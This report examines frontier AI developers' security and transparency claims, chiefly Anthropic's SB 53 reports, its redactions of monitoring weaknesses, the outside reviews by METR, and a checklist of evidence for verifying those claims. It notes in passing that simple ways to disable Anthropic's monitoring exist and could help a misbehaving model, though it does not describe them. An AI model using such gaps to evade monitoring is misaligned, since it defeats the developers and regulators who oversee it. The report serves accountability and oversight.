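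Anthropic (2026) concedes in a policy proposal that "transparency alone is not sufficient" for advanced AI. It would be better to require a live test and let regulators see the result, because developers could then choose their own methods but couldn't pass by writing a vague framework.

Anyone checking Anthropic's compliance with SB 53 needs its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's best-known policy, is separate and voluntary.

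### Which attackers developers claim to stop

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic admits in its August 2026 Risk Report that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and adds that no other frontier developer's protections do either. An earlier version of its standard, quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, did cover state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

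Other developers' frameworks don't contradict Anthropic's claim about them, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that safeguards must withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", as Delaney and colleagues quote it. That sounds broader than Anthropic's promise, but OpenAI doesn't specify the actors' skill or access, so it's unclear whether they include an engineer who works with the weights. Google DeepMind recommends RAND security levels but doesn't state which one its own systems reach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security in 11 developers' policies, so most developers promise some protection for their weights.

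Anthropic's claim about the industry is therefore plausible, and it fits RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, and the claim makes Anthropic's own gap look normal. Google has faced state hackers since at least 2009 and may be closer to the higher bar than Anthropic is, but outsiders can't tell without test results.

Independent gradings don't establish whether a developer's defences work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers' written commitments against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It didn't score what the companies actually did, so a developer with excellent security and a vague document would score badly. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice of each of its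 peers would have scored 54%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, which is worrying because internal auditors could check the settings behind a policy.

Anthropic's current security standard falls short of what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says models that can dramatically speed up AI research probably need security roughly in line with SL4. It also recommends controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations alone. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had met the policy's threshold for such acceleration, based on what it expects from future models. If so, it needs, or will soon need, protection against the insiders its current standard leaves out.

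### What redaction hides, and what a reviewer can settle

A developer has good reason to keep some details of its defences secret. ai.rud.is reports that there are simple ways to turn off Anthropic's monitoring, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted August report. Publishing these methods would help a hostile employee or a misbehaving model. For the same reason, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex.

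Redaction can also make weak defences look strong. Anthropic hid caveats about its weight controls, and readers of the public version can't tell how serious they are. A caveat might be that a control doesn't yet cover an old test cluster, which would hardly matter, or that the egress limit is too high to slow a thief, which would undo much of the protection. In the February report, Anthropic redacted a whole appendix, including its title.

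SB 53 partly guards against the misuse of redactions. A developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators could later compare the two. Signatories to the EU Code give the regulator an unredacted report from the start, except where national security law requires redactions. They also keep detailed records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

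Developers could publish more of their security test results without exposing their methods. They could report how many tests they ran, what access the testers started with, the furthest asset the testers reached and how long it took to detect them. These details give an attacker little help once the developer has fixed the faults.

For the rest, the public has to rely on someone who has seen the private version. METR used material the public couldn't see to review the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. It wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." So a reviewer with confidential access can still disagree in public. In October 2026, METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's reporting, from the August report. Examples that Anthropic had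 withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A confidential review can settle whether a hidden caveat is minor, whether a control was running on a given date, and whether a published summary matches the full test results. It can't rule out faults that nobody looked for or an intruder who left no trace. The public also has to trust the reviewer, so it matters who chose them, who pays them and what they may publish.

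Anthropic's policy sensibly bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and requires them to publish their opinion of its redactions. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report is both significantly redacted and about a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. According to thezvi, the trust that oversees Anthropic had not used its power to request a full review by August. The policy also provides for a yearly outside check, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This check could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time, but not that its defences would stop a thief with a contractor's account from reaching the model weights.

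### Checklist

| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| "We have a SOC 2 report" | The full Type II report, with its dates, scope, exceptions and excluded suppliers |
| "Few people can reach the weights" | A list from the live permission system, including everyone who can change it |
| "Two people approve every access" | The result of an attempt to get past approval from one administrator's account |
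| "Leavers lose access within a day" | A comparison of all leavers, including vendors' staff, with live accounts |
| "We monitor internal use" | The share of each kind of traffic covered, and the time taken to notice the last planted misuse |
| "We can cut off a vendor quickly" | The time in the last drill until every credential stopped working |
| "We protect against insiders" | The definition of an insider, the exclusions, and a test from an engineer's account |
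| "We comply with the law" | The framework that the law makes binding, and records showing that staff follow it |
| "We redact only for security" | A published opinion from an independent reviewer who has read the full version |
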